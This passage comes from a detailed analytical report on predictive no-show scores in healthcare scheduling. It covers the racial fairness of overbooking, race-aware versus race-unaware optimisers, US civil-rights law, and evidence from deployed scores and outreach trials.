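Shanklin and colleagues generalise these results into a method they call decoupling. They consider the model that predicts separately from the optimiser that decides, rather than judging the whole AI system as fair or unfair, and ask where a change would do least damage. They recommend changing the optimiser if the predictions are accurate, and otherwise working on the model, perhaps by altering its training data. They think people have neglected the optimiser because it is often so simple. In hiring, for instance, it may just pick the candidates with the highest scores.

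A clinic can also change the optimiser by adding a constraint instead of changing the objective. If 30% of patients are Black, the clinic could reserve at least 20% of the good slots for Black patients and at least 60% for others. A version that doesn't use race would reserve at least 20% of the good slots for the third of patients with the highest no-show risk. Shanklin and colleagues suggest similar quotas for bank loans, where the optimiser would otherwise approve whichever set of applicants has the highest expected profit. They expect quotas to work better there than deleting inputs, but they present no test of this.

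These quotas are fairly loose. The clinic would meet its quota even if Black patients got only their reserved 20% of the good slots and the other 70% of patients got the remaining 80%. Each non-Black patient would then be 1.7 times as likely as each Black patient to get a good slot.

Separating the score from the optimiser is useful because it shows that a clinic can keep an accurate score without accepting the schedule that usually follows from it. But the figures only weakly support the advice to change the optimiser rather than the score. Dropping inputs and using the race-unaware objective have the same 4% cost and leave similar gaps, of 10% and 8%. The large improvement comes with the race-aware objective, which, unlike those two remedies, uses race. None of the four remedies uses race to adjust the predictions while leaving the optimiser unchanged, so the comparison can't separate the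 benefit of changing the optimiser from the benefit of using race.

### Why fairness was nearly free

In 2019, Samorani attributed this to the method's ability to find near-optimal schedules quickly. A session can have many schedules with almost the same cost, and the standard optimiser picks the one with the lowest cost even if the difference is a fraction of a percent. When two schedules are that close, a clinic can choose the fairer one with very little increase in cost.

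The number of close alternatives depends on how much the groups overlap in risk. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients at a clinic are Black, and half of the Black patients and 30% of the others are likely no-shows. The likely no-shows are then 15 Black patients and 21 others, so the optimiser can usually find one who is not Black to put in a bad slot. The clinic in the study had a similar racial mix, which may partly explain why its loss was so small.

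Removing the disparity adds much more to the schedule cost when the groups' show probabilities overlap less. If M in the example had a show probability of 0.90 instead of 0.72, swapping K for M would add 30% to the schedule cost instead of 2.7%. A clinic could face this problem if nearly all its poorer patients belonged to one racial group. The problem could also arise in short sessions, where the optimiser has only a few patients to choose from, even if the groups overlap well across the whole clinic. More informative scores might make it worse by giving different scores to patients whom a cruder model would have scored alike.

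"Nearly free" also refers to the schedule cost, which combines everyone's minutes into a weighted total. In the INFORMS press release, Harris calls the race-aware method a "rare win-win-win situation" in response to the worry that reliable patients would suffer. That can't be right within a single session, because the standard schedule already has the lowest schedule cost available. If Black patients wait less, other patients' waiting, the doctor's idle time or the overtime has to rise by at least as much in the weighted total. Santa Clara Magazine's *Unhealthy AI* says more candidly that White patients would have to share the wait.

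The changes in waiting time may be small. If Black patients wait 13 minutes and the others 10, and Black patients are 30% of those who come, equalising waits without changing the total would give everyone a wait of 10.9 minutes. Black patients would each wait 2.1 minutes less and the others 0.9 minutes more. Many people would accept that, but the race-aware objective doesn't guarantee it, because it gives no weight to the other group's waiting until that group waits longer. Up to that point, the optimiser can add to those patients' waits whenever that reduces the doctor's idle time or overtime. A clinic that adopts the method should therefore check both groups' waits in minutes as well as the gap between them.

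Everyone could still gain in the long run if shorter waits improved Black patients' attendance, because better attendance makes every schedule easier to run. But there is little direct evidence that shorter waits would improve their attendance.

### Does the result hold elsewhere?

Santa Clara Magazine reports that healthcare facilities got in touch about replacing their old algorithm with the new one. It doesn't name the facilities or give results from their waiting rooms. The 30%, the 1% and the figures between them come from one clinic's patients, and another clinic could get quite different numbers from the same method.

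Later research has addressed the disparity without measuring it again. Bauerhenne and colleagues cite the racial disparity as one reason to replace weighted sums with guaranteed maximum waits. Their scheduler has the number of patients who will miss their visits but not their identities, much like the option without individual predictions, so differences in no-show risk can't cause one group to get the bad slots. A gap could still arise because one of their rules orders patients by how uncertain their visit lengths are, and that uncertainty might also differ between groups.

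Harris thinks other clinics that adopt the method of Samorani and colleagues should first measure the differences between their own patient groups. Harris said the team chose race because its first analyses had found a difference between Black and White patients. A clinic that found a gap between men and women could use a "sex-aware" objective instead. This approach is sensible, but it is harder to apply to several characteristics at once. A clinic that balances waits by race, sex and age together might have only one or two patients from each combination in a session, and reducing one gap could widen another.

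The study also leaves out how long patients wait to get an appointment. This matters for judging overbooking as a whole, since it benefits patients mainly by giving them earlier appointments. According to Santa Clara Magazine, Samorani went on to examine whether Black patients wait longer for an appointment as well as longer in the clinic.

### The argument over using race

The study's ethical premise, as quoted by Jercich, is that it is "fundamentally unethical to punish black patients" for a lower predicted show rate. On this view, these patients miss more visits because of hardships rooted in past discrimination, so giving them worse slots penalises them again for that discrimination. Harris makes the same point by asking whether a patient who can't get transport is really at fault for missing a visit.

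Shanklin and colleagues also argue from widely used principles of AI ethics that the standard schedules violate the duties to avoid harm, to do good and to be just. They say that these schedules put Black patients in bad slots "because of ethno-racial identity". That overstates the case, since by their own account the standard optimiser receives show probabilities and is not given anyone's race. Black patients are still harmed, though, because they wait just as long whether race is the reason for their slots or only correlated with it.

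The main objection is that the race-aware objective assigns slots by race. In the invented session, M is slightly more reliable than K but gets the shared slot because M is White. M may also have a long bus journey or a job with no paid leave. If clinics shouldn't penalise people for hardship they didn't choose, that applies to M as much as to K, and the race-aware schedule moves the burden from K to M.

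Shanklin and colleagues call reluctance to use race "squeamishness" and argue that colour-blind policies help preserve institutional racism by ignoring the signs of it. They cite many scholars and activists who hold that avoiding racist acts isn't enough and that people must actively oppose racist systems. They don't claim that the race-aware method is best for every use. Their argument is a reasonable case for measuring outcomes by race, because a clinic that never looks at the gap can't correct it. It is less convincing as an answer to M, who could accept all of it and still ask why correcting the gap should take up their morning.

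People who want to avoid racial classification can defend the race-unaware objective, or a quota for patients with high no-show scores. Both treat J, K and M by the same rule. A quota would reach poor patients of every race, and it would help Black patients to the extent that their no-show risk is higher. The drawbacks are the 8% gap that remained in the study under the race-unaware objective and a larger loss of efficiency.

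The better method therefore depends on which wrong the clinic wants to correct. A rule based on risk is a better fit if the concern is that scores penalise individuals for hardship. But if the concern is that Black patients as a group get worse care than others, in a country with a long history of that, a rule that leaves them waiting 8% longer corrects only part of the problem. The study draws on both ideas, but only the one about groups requires the optimiser to know a patient's race.

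### What US law allows

Samorani told Healthcare Brew in 2023 that the use of protected characteristics is regulated in lending and hiring but "quite unregulated" in healthcare. In 2022, Shanklin and colleagues noted that 2019 guidelines from the Food and Drug Administration had advised against using such data in critical tasks like diagnosis, but reasoned that scheduling was probably not critical.

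General civil rights law covers most clinics. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, and Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies that prohibition to health programmes. A clinic that takes Medicaid payments has to comply with both.

The 2024 rule under Section 1557 added a requirement that healthcare organisations make reasonable efforts to find out which of their "patient care decision support tools" use race or other protected characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. But this duty covers only tools that support clinical decisions, and the Department of Health and Human Services named patient scheduling as an example of a use outside it. A clinic therefore doesn't have to review its scheduling software under this part of the rule, though the general prohibition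 on discrimination still applies to the software.

That prohibition is a bigger problem for the remedy than for the standard schedule. A race-aware objective deliberately treats patients differently by race, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, partly under Title VI. Courts might treat a scheduling objective differently, since much less is at stake in half an hour in a waiting room than in a place at Harvard. But the legal risk is higher than when the study appeared in 2021.

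A clinic that changes its objective to remove a racial gap may not be able to use good intentions as a defence either. Shanklin and colleagues cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case in which the city of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was itself racial discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for using the results. The case concerned employment law, but the clinic's change is similar because it also responds to a difference in outcomes by race.

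The standard schedule causes the disparity, but under American law it poses less legal risk to a clinic than the study's most effective way of removing it, because the schedule's effect on Black patients is unintended. The Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private individuals can't sue to enforce the Title VI regulations on unintended effects, and a 2025 executive order told federal agencies to make enforcing such rules a low priority.

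Race-unaware methods carry less legal risk, since a quota for high no-show scores doesn't classify anybody by race, but they don't eliminate it. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a model without race can still discriminate through proxies such as zip code, and that the rules on this vary by country and use. An opponent might also challenge a race-neutral quota if the clinic adopted it specifically to change racial outcomes. To avoid these disputes, a clinic could use a waiting guarantee for everyone, or open more slots and double-book less, and accept more idle time.

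## Deployed no-show scores: what hospital records show

Samorani and colleagues simulated waits using one clinic's records. Many hospitals already use no-show scores to schedule real patients. Their records show how accurate the scores are and how staff use them to book appointments, but contain much less information about who ends up waiting.

### The score built into Epic's software

Epic's health-record software includes a no-show score, and Agovi and colleagues report that more than 142 healthcare organisations use it. In 2020, Murray, Wachter and Cucina published a case study of the score at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The score's inputs included ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, according to *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations* in Becker's Hospital Review. Flagel also lists religion and past no-shows.

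The researchers warned that if clinics used the score to choose whom to double-book, resources could end up "being systematically diverted from individuals who are already marginalized". They gave the example of a patient with obesity who struggles to get around, arrives on time and finds the slot overbooked. They rebuilt the model without personal characteristics, but that didn't solve the problem, because a patient's history of missed visits may reflect a lack of time off work. Simulations by Samorani and colleagues later supported this judgement, since removing the socio-economic inputs left about a third of the racial gap.

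UCSF kept a revised score but ruled out overbooking. Twelve clinics used the score only for steps meant to help patients, such as targeted outreach, and their no-show rates fell by an average of 9% from the year before. This is a relative change, so a clinic that started at 20% would end at about 18%. Comparing with the previous year accounts for seasonal differences, but not for other changes at the clinics. By ruling out overbooking, UCSF also accepted that such a clinic would still have about 18 empty slots in every 100, some of which could have gone to patients waiting for an appointment.

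Some accounts of the Epic score go further than this evidence. The Regulatory Review's *Patient Versus Algorithm* (2023) says that the tool "apparently" encouraged providers to double-book low-income patients, which risked more missed visits and then more double-booking. It also reports that Sharona Hoffman and Andy Podgurski, of Case Western Reserve University, argue that unintentional discrimination by medical AI may violate federal civil rights law. The San Francisco team foresaw the harm from the score's inputs and rejected double-booking as unfair before any patient had to wait, so their study can't confirm that any double-booking took place.

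Some newer products leave out race from the start. Slides from Azara Healthcare, a health-data company, describe a score that excludes race, ethnicity and ZIP code but uses each patient's no-show history. In one preliminary test, 19.8% of all appointments ended in a no-show, compared with 63% of the highest-scoring tenth of appointments. Patients still came to the other 37% of those appointments.

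### How well the Epic score predicts

The Texas clinics in Agovi and colleagues' study belong to JPS Health Network, a safety-net system. The study tested the first version of Epic's score on one appointment per patient, and 23.0% of patients missed theirs. The table's third column shows the average predicted risk divided by the actual no-show rate, so a figure below 1 means the score understated the group's risk.

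| Patients | AUC | Predicted risk ÷ actual rate | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Hispanic | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Non-Hispanic White | 0.60 | 1.05 | 0.52 |
| Non-Hispanic, other groups | 0.53 | 1.27 | 0.18 |

An AUC of 0.58 is only slightly better than chance, with about 42 of every 100 pairs of patients in the wrong order.

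The average predicted risk was almost exactly right, but the individual scores were too extreme. The calibration slope measures this. It comes from fitting the equation

log-odds of a no-show = constant + slope × log-odds of the score

A slope of 1 means the scores are spread as widely as the real risks. With a slope of 0.41, high scores are too high and low scores are too low. For example, if a score of 23% is correct, patients with a score of 50% have a real risk of about 33%, and patients with a score of 10% have a real risk of about 17%.

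This matters for overbooking because the clinic picks patients with high scores to share slots. If two patients each have a no-show score of 50%, the clinic expects both to come 25% of the time. If their real risk is 33% each, both come 45% of the time. A clinic could therefore book the right total number of extra patients and still have both patients arrive for the same slot far more often than it planned for.

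For Black patients, the score was too low on average. In a group with an average score of 24%, about 28% would miss their visits. Correcting this error could make Black patients wait longer. Suppose a clinic has to double-book either a Black patient with a score of 30% or a White patient with a score of 32%. It picks the White patient, who has the higher score. If the clinic then divides each score by the ratio of predicted to actual no-shows in the patient's group, the scores become 35% and 30%, and it double-books the Black patient instead. The new scores are more accurate on average, but using them shifts waiting to the group that already had the higher no-show risk.

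Correcting only the slope would not have this effect, because it leaves the patients' order unchanged. The clinic would learn that its shared slots are riskier than it thought, so it might double-book less often.

The same error causes the opposite kind of harm when a clinic uses the score to offer help. If staff phone everyone with a score of at least 30%, a Black patient with a real risk of 34% might have a score of 29% and get no call. Agovi and colleagues warn that some racial and ethnic groups could miss out on outreach this way, depending on the cut-off. Scores for patients in the smallest racial groups were about a quarter too high and did little to distinguish those likely to miss appointments from those likely to attend, so overbooking would put these patients in shared slots largely by mistake.

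Agovi and colleagues also measured the score's net benefit, which counts the no-shows that a cut-off correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. At a cut-off of 25%, each false alarm subtracts a third of what a correct flag adds. Using the score gave a modestly higher net benefit than contacting everybody or nobody at some cut-offs between 20% and 30%. When the researchers used the definition of a no-show from the score's second version, discrimination improved but this advantage disappeared. The study used scores from three to seven days before the visit, and other hospitals may get different results.

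#### Weather, evenings and rescheduled visits

A much larger record comes from Mount Sinai, a health system in New York. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose a standard way to record every use of a medical model. They applied it to Epic's no-show score between May and December 2025, logging 2.9 million predictions for 791,319 patients. The AUC was 0.646, somewhat better than in Texas, though the two sites may have used different versions of the score.

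During severe weather, including heat waves, flash floods and winter storms, the no-show rate rose by an average of 5.46 percentage points from a baseline of 18.8%, and the model's AUC fell by up to 0.084. A storm probably keeps some reliable patients at home, so their past attendance is a weaker predictor of whether they will come. These less accurate predictions may do little harm to patients in shared slots, because extra absences make collisions less likely. The clinic loses more, since it has unexpected empty slots.

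Errors on ordinary days could cause more crowding. The score overstated no-shows by 5.4 to 13.0 points for morning, afternoon and night appointments. If ten patients in a session each have scores ten points too high, the clinic would expect one more absence than it gets and might book an extra patient. The score understated evening no-shows by much more, with a predicted rate of 31.7% and an actual rate of 58.5%. But evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the records, and many were for women's health, which was uncommon at other times.

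The score also overstated the increase in no-show risk for appointments that staff had changed after booking. Its predicted risk was 10.2 points higher for these appointments, while the actual no-show rate was only 3.8 points higher. A patient could therefore end up in a shared slot because the clinic had changed their appointment for its own convenience.

Flagel notes that Mount Sinai leaves the response to a high score to local practice, which varies by department. A central log of predictions therefore can't show how often a score led to a phone call, led to a double booking or went unused.

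### How a score becomes an extra booking

Marshfield Clinic, a rural health system in Wisconsin, allows at most two extra bookings per provider per day. The Marshfield paper, *Development of an evidence-based model*, recommends one extra booking for every six at-risk appointments, meaning those with a score of at least 0.4. In the test records, 60,844 of 252,017 appointments met that cut-off, and patients missed 17.5% of these, or about one in six.

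A score of 0.4 here does not mean a 40% risk of a missed visit. A clinic that treated it as one would expect at least 2.4 absences among six at-risk patients and might book two or three extra people. Marshfield avoided this overbooking by using the observed no-show rate. Even so, if patients miss visits independently, all six at-risk patients will come about 32% of the time, and the extra patient will then fit in only if someone outside the six stays away.

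Marshfield's inputs include ethnicity, language, insurance type and measures of social vulnerability, so the concerns raised at UCSF also apply here. According to the paper, staff were using the system and early feedback was broadly positive. The paper leaves waiting times, patient satisfaction and revenue to later publications.

At the New Orleans clinic that Peng describes, staff see a chart of expected absences per hour instead of a table of names and probabilities, so they don't have to label individual patients. Extra bookings still go to the hours with the most expected no-shows, so likely no-shows who do come would sit in the most crowded sessions.

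#### An Italian scanning centre

Parente and colleagues give the most exact account of a rule in use. They describe a large outpatient centre in southern Italy, which began overbooking its magnetic resonance scanners in January 2015. Every evening, the centre ran this procedure for the appointments two days ahead:

1. Take a cautious estimate of each patient's no-show probability (the lower end of its 95% confidence interval) and multiply it by the length of the scan.
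2. Add up the resulting minutes across the booked appointments until they cover another scan.
3. Create an extra slot next to the booking with the highest no-show probability.
4. Give the slot to the next person who asks for an appointment.

For example, if every scan takes 30 minutes and every cautious no-show estimate is 15%, each booking adds 4.5 minutes of expected unused time. Seven bookings add 31.5 minutes, enough for one extra slot.

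The newcomer benefits by getting a scan within two days. But in this centre's records, patients were more likely to come when the delay between booking and scan was short. The patient with the highest no-show risk therefore shares a slot with somebody who will probably attend. As the four-patient example showed, both patients turn up for such a slot more often than for one shared by two likely no-shows.

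The centre compared 112 days with overbooking and 62 days without it. Hourly revenue was 15.4% higher on the overbooked days. Waiting rose by 6.2 minutes and overtime by 10 minutes, while idle time fell by 9.1 minutes, but none of these three differences was statistically significant. Parente and colleagues conclude that overbooking can improve efficiency without harming the quality of care.

The waiting figures are too uncertain to support that. The test statistic for waiting was 0.34, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 30 minutes less to 42 minutes more. The paper reports the 6.2 minutes as a 3.66% rise, which implies a starting point of about 170 minutes, so the figure may be a daily total instead of one patient's wait. The centre also didn't choose the overbooked days at random, so those days may have differed in other ways.

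The effect on waits is clearer in Parente and colleagues' own simulation, which compares many simulated days with and without overbooking. With five scanners and 15% no-shows, overbooking lengthened waits by an average of 2.7 minutes, a statistically significant increase. The increase is small partly because the simulation assumes that patients can use whichever scanner is free first. It is also an average over all patients, whereas the rule adds slots next to particular patients, whose waits may have increased by more.

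#### A projection that reads like a trial

*Preventing Patient Absenteeism* (2015) tested a no-show score at an endoscopy clinic for military veterans in Los Angeles. The clinic booked no extra patients. Instead, the researchers scored 1,197 patients before their appointments, checked who came, and calculated what would have happened if other people had filled the predicted gaps. This calculation produced the abstract's figure of an average of 0.51 unused appointments per day under predictive overbooking, compared with 6.18 under ordinary booking. The study was a fair test of the score, which had an AUC of 0.75, but it could not measure how overbooking affected patients' waiting times.

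The clinic's records also suggest that the main disparity won't always be racial. Race and ethnicity did not significantly predict no-shows there, but mood disorders and substance use disorders did. If the clinic had double-booked by score, people with mental illness might have borne much of the extra waiting, and an audit that checked only for a racial gap could have missed this.

#### Back-up bookings in the NHS

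NHS England's *NHS pilots artificial intelligence software to cut missed hospital appointments* (2023) announced a pilot of Deep Medical's software at Mid and South Essex, a hospital trust where patients missed 8% of appointments. According to pharmaphorum's *NHS will expand use of waiting list-busting AI after pilot*, the software uses information about jobs, childcare, traffic and weather to find patients who are unlikely to come. It offers them more convenient times, such as evenings for those who can't take time off during the day, and adds "back-up bookings" to doctors' lists.

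The trade publication Digital Health reports that missed appointments fell by 30% over six months. The pilot prevented 377 missed appointments, and the trust saw 1,910 additional patients. At most 377 of those patients could be people who would otherwise have missed their visits, so most must have filled other gaps. Back-up bookings are a likely source, though the software may also have helped the trust refill cancelled slots.

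Convenient appointment times help patients with high scores, while back-up bookings may make them wait. The trust introduced both together, so the totals don't show the effect of each. The headline results don't include waiting times in the clinic or a breakdown of who was double-booked.

The forecasts are also much larger than the pilot's results. NHS England predicted 80,000 to 100,000 extra patients a year at full scale, which is 21 to 26 times the pilot's annual rate. NHS Innovation Accelerator's *Deep Medical* describes the pilot as independently assessed but forecasts 142,000 extra appointments a year. These numbers are expectations, although a pilot in part of a trust could grow a great deal.

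Reports from other hospitals also focus on capacity. *Johns Hopkins researchers develop tool to predict patient no-shows* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports over 70 extra children's appointments a week and a 16% fall in no-shows among the patients most likely to miss visits. Flagel cites a review that found three studies of overbooking guided by predictions and rated the certainty of any effect on no-shows as very low.

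### What a before-and-after study can't establish

The largest improvement in attendance comes from primary care centres in the United Arab Emirates. *Real-Time Analytics and AI for Managing No-Show Appointments in Primary Health Care* (AlSerkal, Ibrahim and colleagues) describes a dashboard that combined no-show scores with live information about queues and staff. Coordinators contacted high-risk patients to confirm or move their visits, and the centres did not use the scores for overbooking. The no-show rate fell from 20.8% of 67,429 booked appointments to 10.3% of 67,964.

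The first figure covers July to September 2022 and the second November 2022 to January 2023. The difference is far too large to be chance. AlSerkal and colleagues say it "could be attributed to our intervention", but it could also be seasonal. July to September includes the hottest weeks of the year and the summer holidays, and at Mount Sinai, heat waves were among the events linked to more no-shows.

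All the centres began using the dashboard in October 2022, so the study had no comparison group. If the no-show rate at similar centres without it had fallen by six percentage points over the same months, the dashboard would account for about 4.6 points of the 10.6-point fall. The study could have measured the dashboard's effect if half the centres had started three months later. Existing controlled tests of outreach are a better guide to how much phone calls help.

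The study also reports that patients' waiting fell by 5.7 minutes. The time stamps show that this figure is for the whole visit.

| Part of the visit | Before (minutes) | After (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration to nurse | 8.4 | 7.2 | −1.2 |
| Ready for doctor to consultation | 16.3 | 15.0 | −1.3 |
| Consultation to checkout | 29.3 | 26.2 | −3.1 |
| Whole visit | 54.2 | 48.5 | −5.7 |

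Waiting for a nurse or doctor fell by only 2.5 minutes, and more than half of the time saved came after the consultation began. Better attendance is unlikely to explain either change. Four in five patients were walk-ins, and if we count both them and the booked patients who came, the centres saw 1.7% more people than before, which would normally lengthen the queue. The improvement could have come from using the dashboard to move staff and patients around, from shorter consultations, or from something unrelated to the software.

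AlSerkal and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure the coordinators' work accurately because it took place outside the health-record system. Flagel also points out that four of the eight authors have ties to the vendor. Together with the missing control group, these facts make the 50.7% reduction a poor estimate of the dashboard's effect, though they don't mean that the dashboard failed.

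### Waits by race or insurance

The Marshfield, Italian, Los Angeles and Emirates papers do not compare waits by race, income or insurance, though some could have done so fairly easily. The Emirates centres had time stamps for each stage of a visit as well as patients' sex and nationality, and the Italian centre recorded whether the public health service or the patient was paying.

In the Toronto children's hospital study, long waits varied with family income, but that doesn't show that overbooking was the cause. Differences between clinics could also produce such a gap. Suppose one clinic is short of doctors and everybody waits 20 minutes, while another of the same size is well staffed and everybody waits 10. If 70% of the first clinic's patients and 30% of the second's are Black, Black patients wait an average of 17 minutes and others wait 13. The gap is 31%, about as large as in the simulations,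 although neither clinic double-books and each treats all its patients alike.

Insurance raises the same problem, since patients with different insurance often go to different clinics. They may also have different kinds of visits, and some may spend longer at the front desk while staff check their coverage.

Measured waiting times also depend on when the wait is taken to begin. Parente and colleagues count from the appointment time or the patient's arrival, whichever is later, while the Emirates study counts from registration. If a patient comes 20 minutes early because of the bus timetable and sees the doctor on time, their wait is zero by the first definition and could be 20 minutes by the second. Patients who depend on infrequent buses could therefore appear to wait longer even if the schedule never delays them. Lateness, which Shanklin and colleagues link to low income, can also lengthen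 a patient's measured wait if a receptionist lets punctual patients go first.

To work out how much of a racial gap in waiting times comes from overbooking, a clinic would need to know which patients had shared slots. Suppose Black patients wait four minutes longer than others in the same clinic. If 30% of them and 15% of the others have shared slots, and sharing adds an average of ten minutes, overbooking explains 1.5 of the four minutes. The clinic could estimate the ten minutes by comparing waits when the other patient in the slot came with waits when they didn't, as in the test of later attendance suggested earlier. It would also have to count delays to the patients booked just after a shared slot. The log that Noori and colleagues propose has a field for outcomes, where a clinic could record both the shared slot and the wait.

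A more direct method is to choose overbooking days at random and compare the racial gap in waiting times on overbooked and ordinary days. If Black patients waited two minutes longer than others on ordinary days and five minutes longer on overbooked days, overbooking would have added three minutes to the gap. The study would have to be large. With 174 days of records, the Italian centre couldn't tell whether overbooking had changed waiting times at all, and a difference between two groups is usually harder to detect than a change in the overall average.

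## Trials that use the score to offer help

Suppose a clinic phones, rather than double-books, ten patients who each have a correct no-show score of 30%. On average, seven would have come without the call. The score is equally accurate either way, but a false alarm now takes a few minutes of a patient's time on the phone instead of half an hour in a waiting room. A score that is too low becomes the more serious error, because the patient gets no call and no offer of a ride.

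Researchers have tested targeted outreach more thoroughly than predictive overbooking. In most of the trials, they contact a random subset of the patients whose risk scores are above a cut-off, then compare their no-show rate with that of the other patients above the cut-off.

### Live calls in Cleveland and Boston

Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues studied adult internal medicine patients at MetroHealth, a safety-net health system in Cleveland, whose no-show score was at least 15%. Between January and September 2022, schedulers phoned a randomly selected group of these patients. If a patient mentioned an obstacle, the scheduler could offer transport or a telehealth visit, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023). Flagel gives the no-show rates for the 2,858 patients in the call group and the 2,982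 who had standard care.

| Patients | Call group | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| All | 33% | 36% |
| Black | 36% | 42% |

Both differences are statistically significant. The calls prevented about one no-show for every 33 patients in the call group and one for every 17 Black patients, so other patients must have benefited less than average. If half the patients were Black, for example, these rounded figures would imply no change for the rest.

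Tarabichi attributes this to minority patients being more likely to answer the phone and less likely to use the online portals that carry ordinary reminders. The study can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the rides and telehealth visits. The university's statement also reports a "36% reduction" in no-shows among Black patients, but 36% seems to be the no-show rate after the calls. A drop from 42% to 36% is a relative reduction of 14%.

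*Targeted Reminder Phone Calls to Patients at High Risk of No-Show*, by Shah, Cronin and colleagues, reports a larger effect at a primary care clinic of Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. The trial enrolled 2,247 patients with a score of at least 15%. All of them received the clinic's automated call three days before the visit. Coordinators also phoned the intervention group a week ahead. Even when patients had confirmed, the coordinators asked, "What are you doing before your appointment?" to get them to plan the day. The no-show rate was 22.8% in the intervention group and 29.2% in the control group.

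Those rates leave out cancelled and rescheduled visits. The outcomes of all booked appointments show where the missing no-shows went.

| Outcome | Intervention | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Patient came | 54.3% | 51.9% |
| No-show | 16.0% | 21.4% |
| Cancelled | 13.1% | 11.5% |
| Rescheduled | 14.2% | 12.2% |
| Other | 2.3% | 3.0% |

No-shows fell by 5.4 percentage points, but attendance rose by only 2.4 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the drop in no-shows seems to have come from patients telling the clinic they weren't coming. That helps the clinic if it can refill the slot, but it does less for a patient who needed the visit.

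### A trial that found no difference

*From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of similar calls for MRI appointments at the University Hospital of Zurich. Over nine months in 2023, 21.9% of the 274 patients selected for calls missed their scans, compared with 22.0% of 460 controls.

Assignment to the groups was not fully random. On the two calling days each week, the hospital randomly assigned high-risk patients to receive a call or no call. On other days, it put all high-risk patients in the control group. If they differed from the patients on calling days, the comparison is biased. The bias is probably small, because the calls covered appointments throughout the week and the day of the week mattered little in the prediction model. Still, comparing only patients from calling days would have avoided it.

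The trial was also too small to rule out a useful effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about six percentage points in the no-show rate to a rise of about six, so it includes the three-point fall seen in Cleveland. McMahon and colleagues had planned for about ten calls a week and a sample large enough to detect one fewer no-show a week. That would be a fall of ten points, more than the calls achieved in either American study.

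Only 158 of the 274 patients answered the call. Their no-show rate was 18.4%, against 26.7% for those who didn't answer. The call may not explain this difference, because people who answer an unexpected call from a hospital probably differ from people who don't. Those who answer may have steadier routines, a working phone or more interest in the scan.

The control group should contain the same mix of people as the call group, 58% who would have answered and 42% who wouldn't. If the call had no effect on anybody, these people would have the same no-show rates as their counterparts in the call group, 18.4% and 26.7% respectively, and the controls would miss 21.9% of their scans overall. They actually missed 22.0%. If the call had helped those who answered, the whole call group should have missed fewer scans than the controls, unless the unanswered calls made people less likely to attend.

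A fairer estimate divides the difference between the whole groups by the share of patients reached. This gives a fall of 0.1 points among those who answered, with a margin of error of about 11 points. McMahon and colleagues suggest that patients who answer the phone may simply be more likely to come anyway.

The same problem affects *No-Show Rates When Phone Appointment Reminders Are Not Directly Delivered*, a study of 250 primary care patients with depression. The no-show rate was 3% after a live conversation, 24% after a message and 39% when nobody answered. A difference that large may be partly an effect of the call, but the comparison can't show how much.

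The Zurich calls might have failed for other reasons. One coordinator made them without a script, and nobody systematically retried the unanswered ones. The score was also weak. Its AUC had fallen to 0.61 in a test just before the trial, partly because the mix of scans had changed, and the control patients' rate of 22.0% was not far above the 16.6% average in the hospital's earlier records.

### The evidence by type of help

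In *Predictive model-based interventions to reduce outpatient no-shows*, Oikonomidi, Norman and colleagues reviewed the trials available by July 2022 and found seven randomised trials and one non-randomised study. The relative risk in the table is the no-show rate with the intervention divided by the rate without it.

| Use of the score | Studies | Relative risk of a no-show | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
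| Phone calls | 3 | 0.61 (median) | Moderate |
| Extra text message | 1 | 0.89 to 0.93 | High |
| Patient navigator | 1 | 0.55 | Moderate |
| Overbooking | 3 | No combined estimate | Very low |

The median for phone calls is probably too optimistic. The three results behind it range from 0.49 to 0.75, and the weakest comes from the Boston trial, by far the largest. That trial assigned patients by the last digit of their record numbers, which staff could have known in advance. Oikonomidi and colleagues rate its randomisation as at high risk of bias. They also conclude that phone calls reduce no-shows but probably don't increase attendance.

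The text message trial covered 158,669 primary care and mental health appointments. High-risk patients in the intervention group got two reminders, while the controls got one. The extra reminder prevented roughly one no-show for every 100 appointments, a small effect from an inexpensive intervention. The effect didn't vary detectably by age, sex, race or the amount patients had to pay.

*Patient navigation based on predictive modeling decreases no-show rates in cancer care* (Percac-Lima, Cronin and colleagues, 2015) tested a navigator, a staff member trained to help patients get to their care, in five cancer clinics. The trial covered the fifth of patients at highest risk of missing appointments. The navigator, who spoke English and Spanish, phoned patients a week before their appointment and again the day before to answer questions and deal with obstacles. The no-show rate was 7.2%, against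 13.1% with usual care. The effect was statistically significant for some groups, including White and African American patients and people with Medicare or commercial insurance, but not for Hispanic or Asian patients, people on Medicaid or people paying for themselves. Some of those groups may have been too small to show an effect. Even so, people running such a programme can't assume that it helps the poorest patients as much as the others.

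The evidence on overbooking is of very low certainty, so it can't establish whether overbooking changes attendance. It comes from the dermatology trial and the Italian scanning centre study described earlier, and from an American endoscopy trial. The three studies measured different outcomes, and their designs leave considerable room for bias.

### Larger trials and a difficult pilot

*Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* (Kavanaugh, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) is the largest trial of score-guided calls. It randomised 59,994 patients at Penn Medicine, a health system based in Philadelphia. Everyone got text reminders, and half also got an automated call that let them confirm, cancel or reschedule. The no-show rate was 9.6% with the call and 11.3% without it. Completed appointments rose from 75.9% to 77.8%, so here the calls did bring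 more people in. Completion rose most among Black patients, which narrowed an existing gap.

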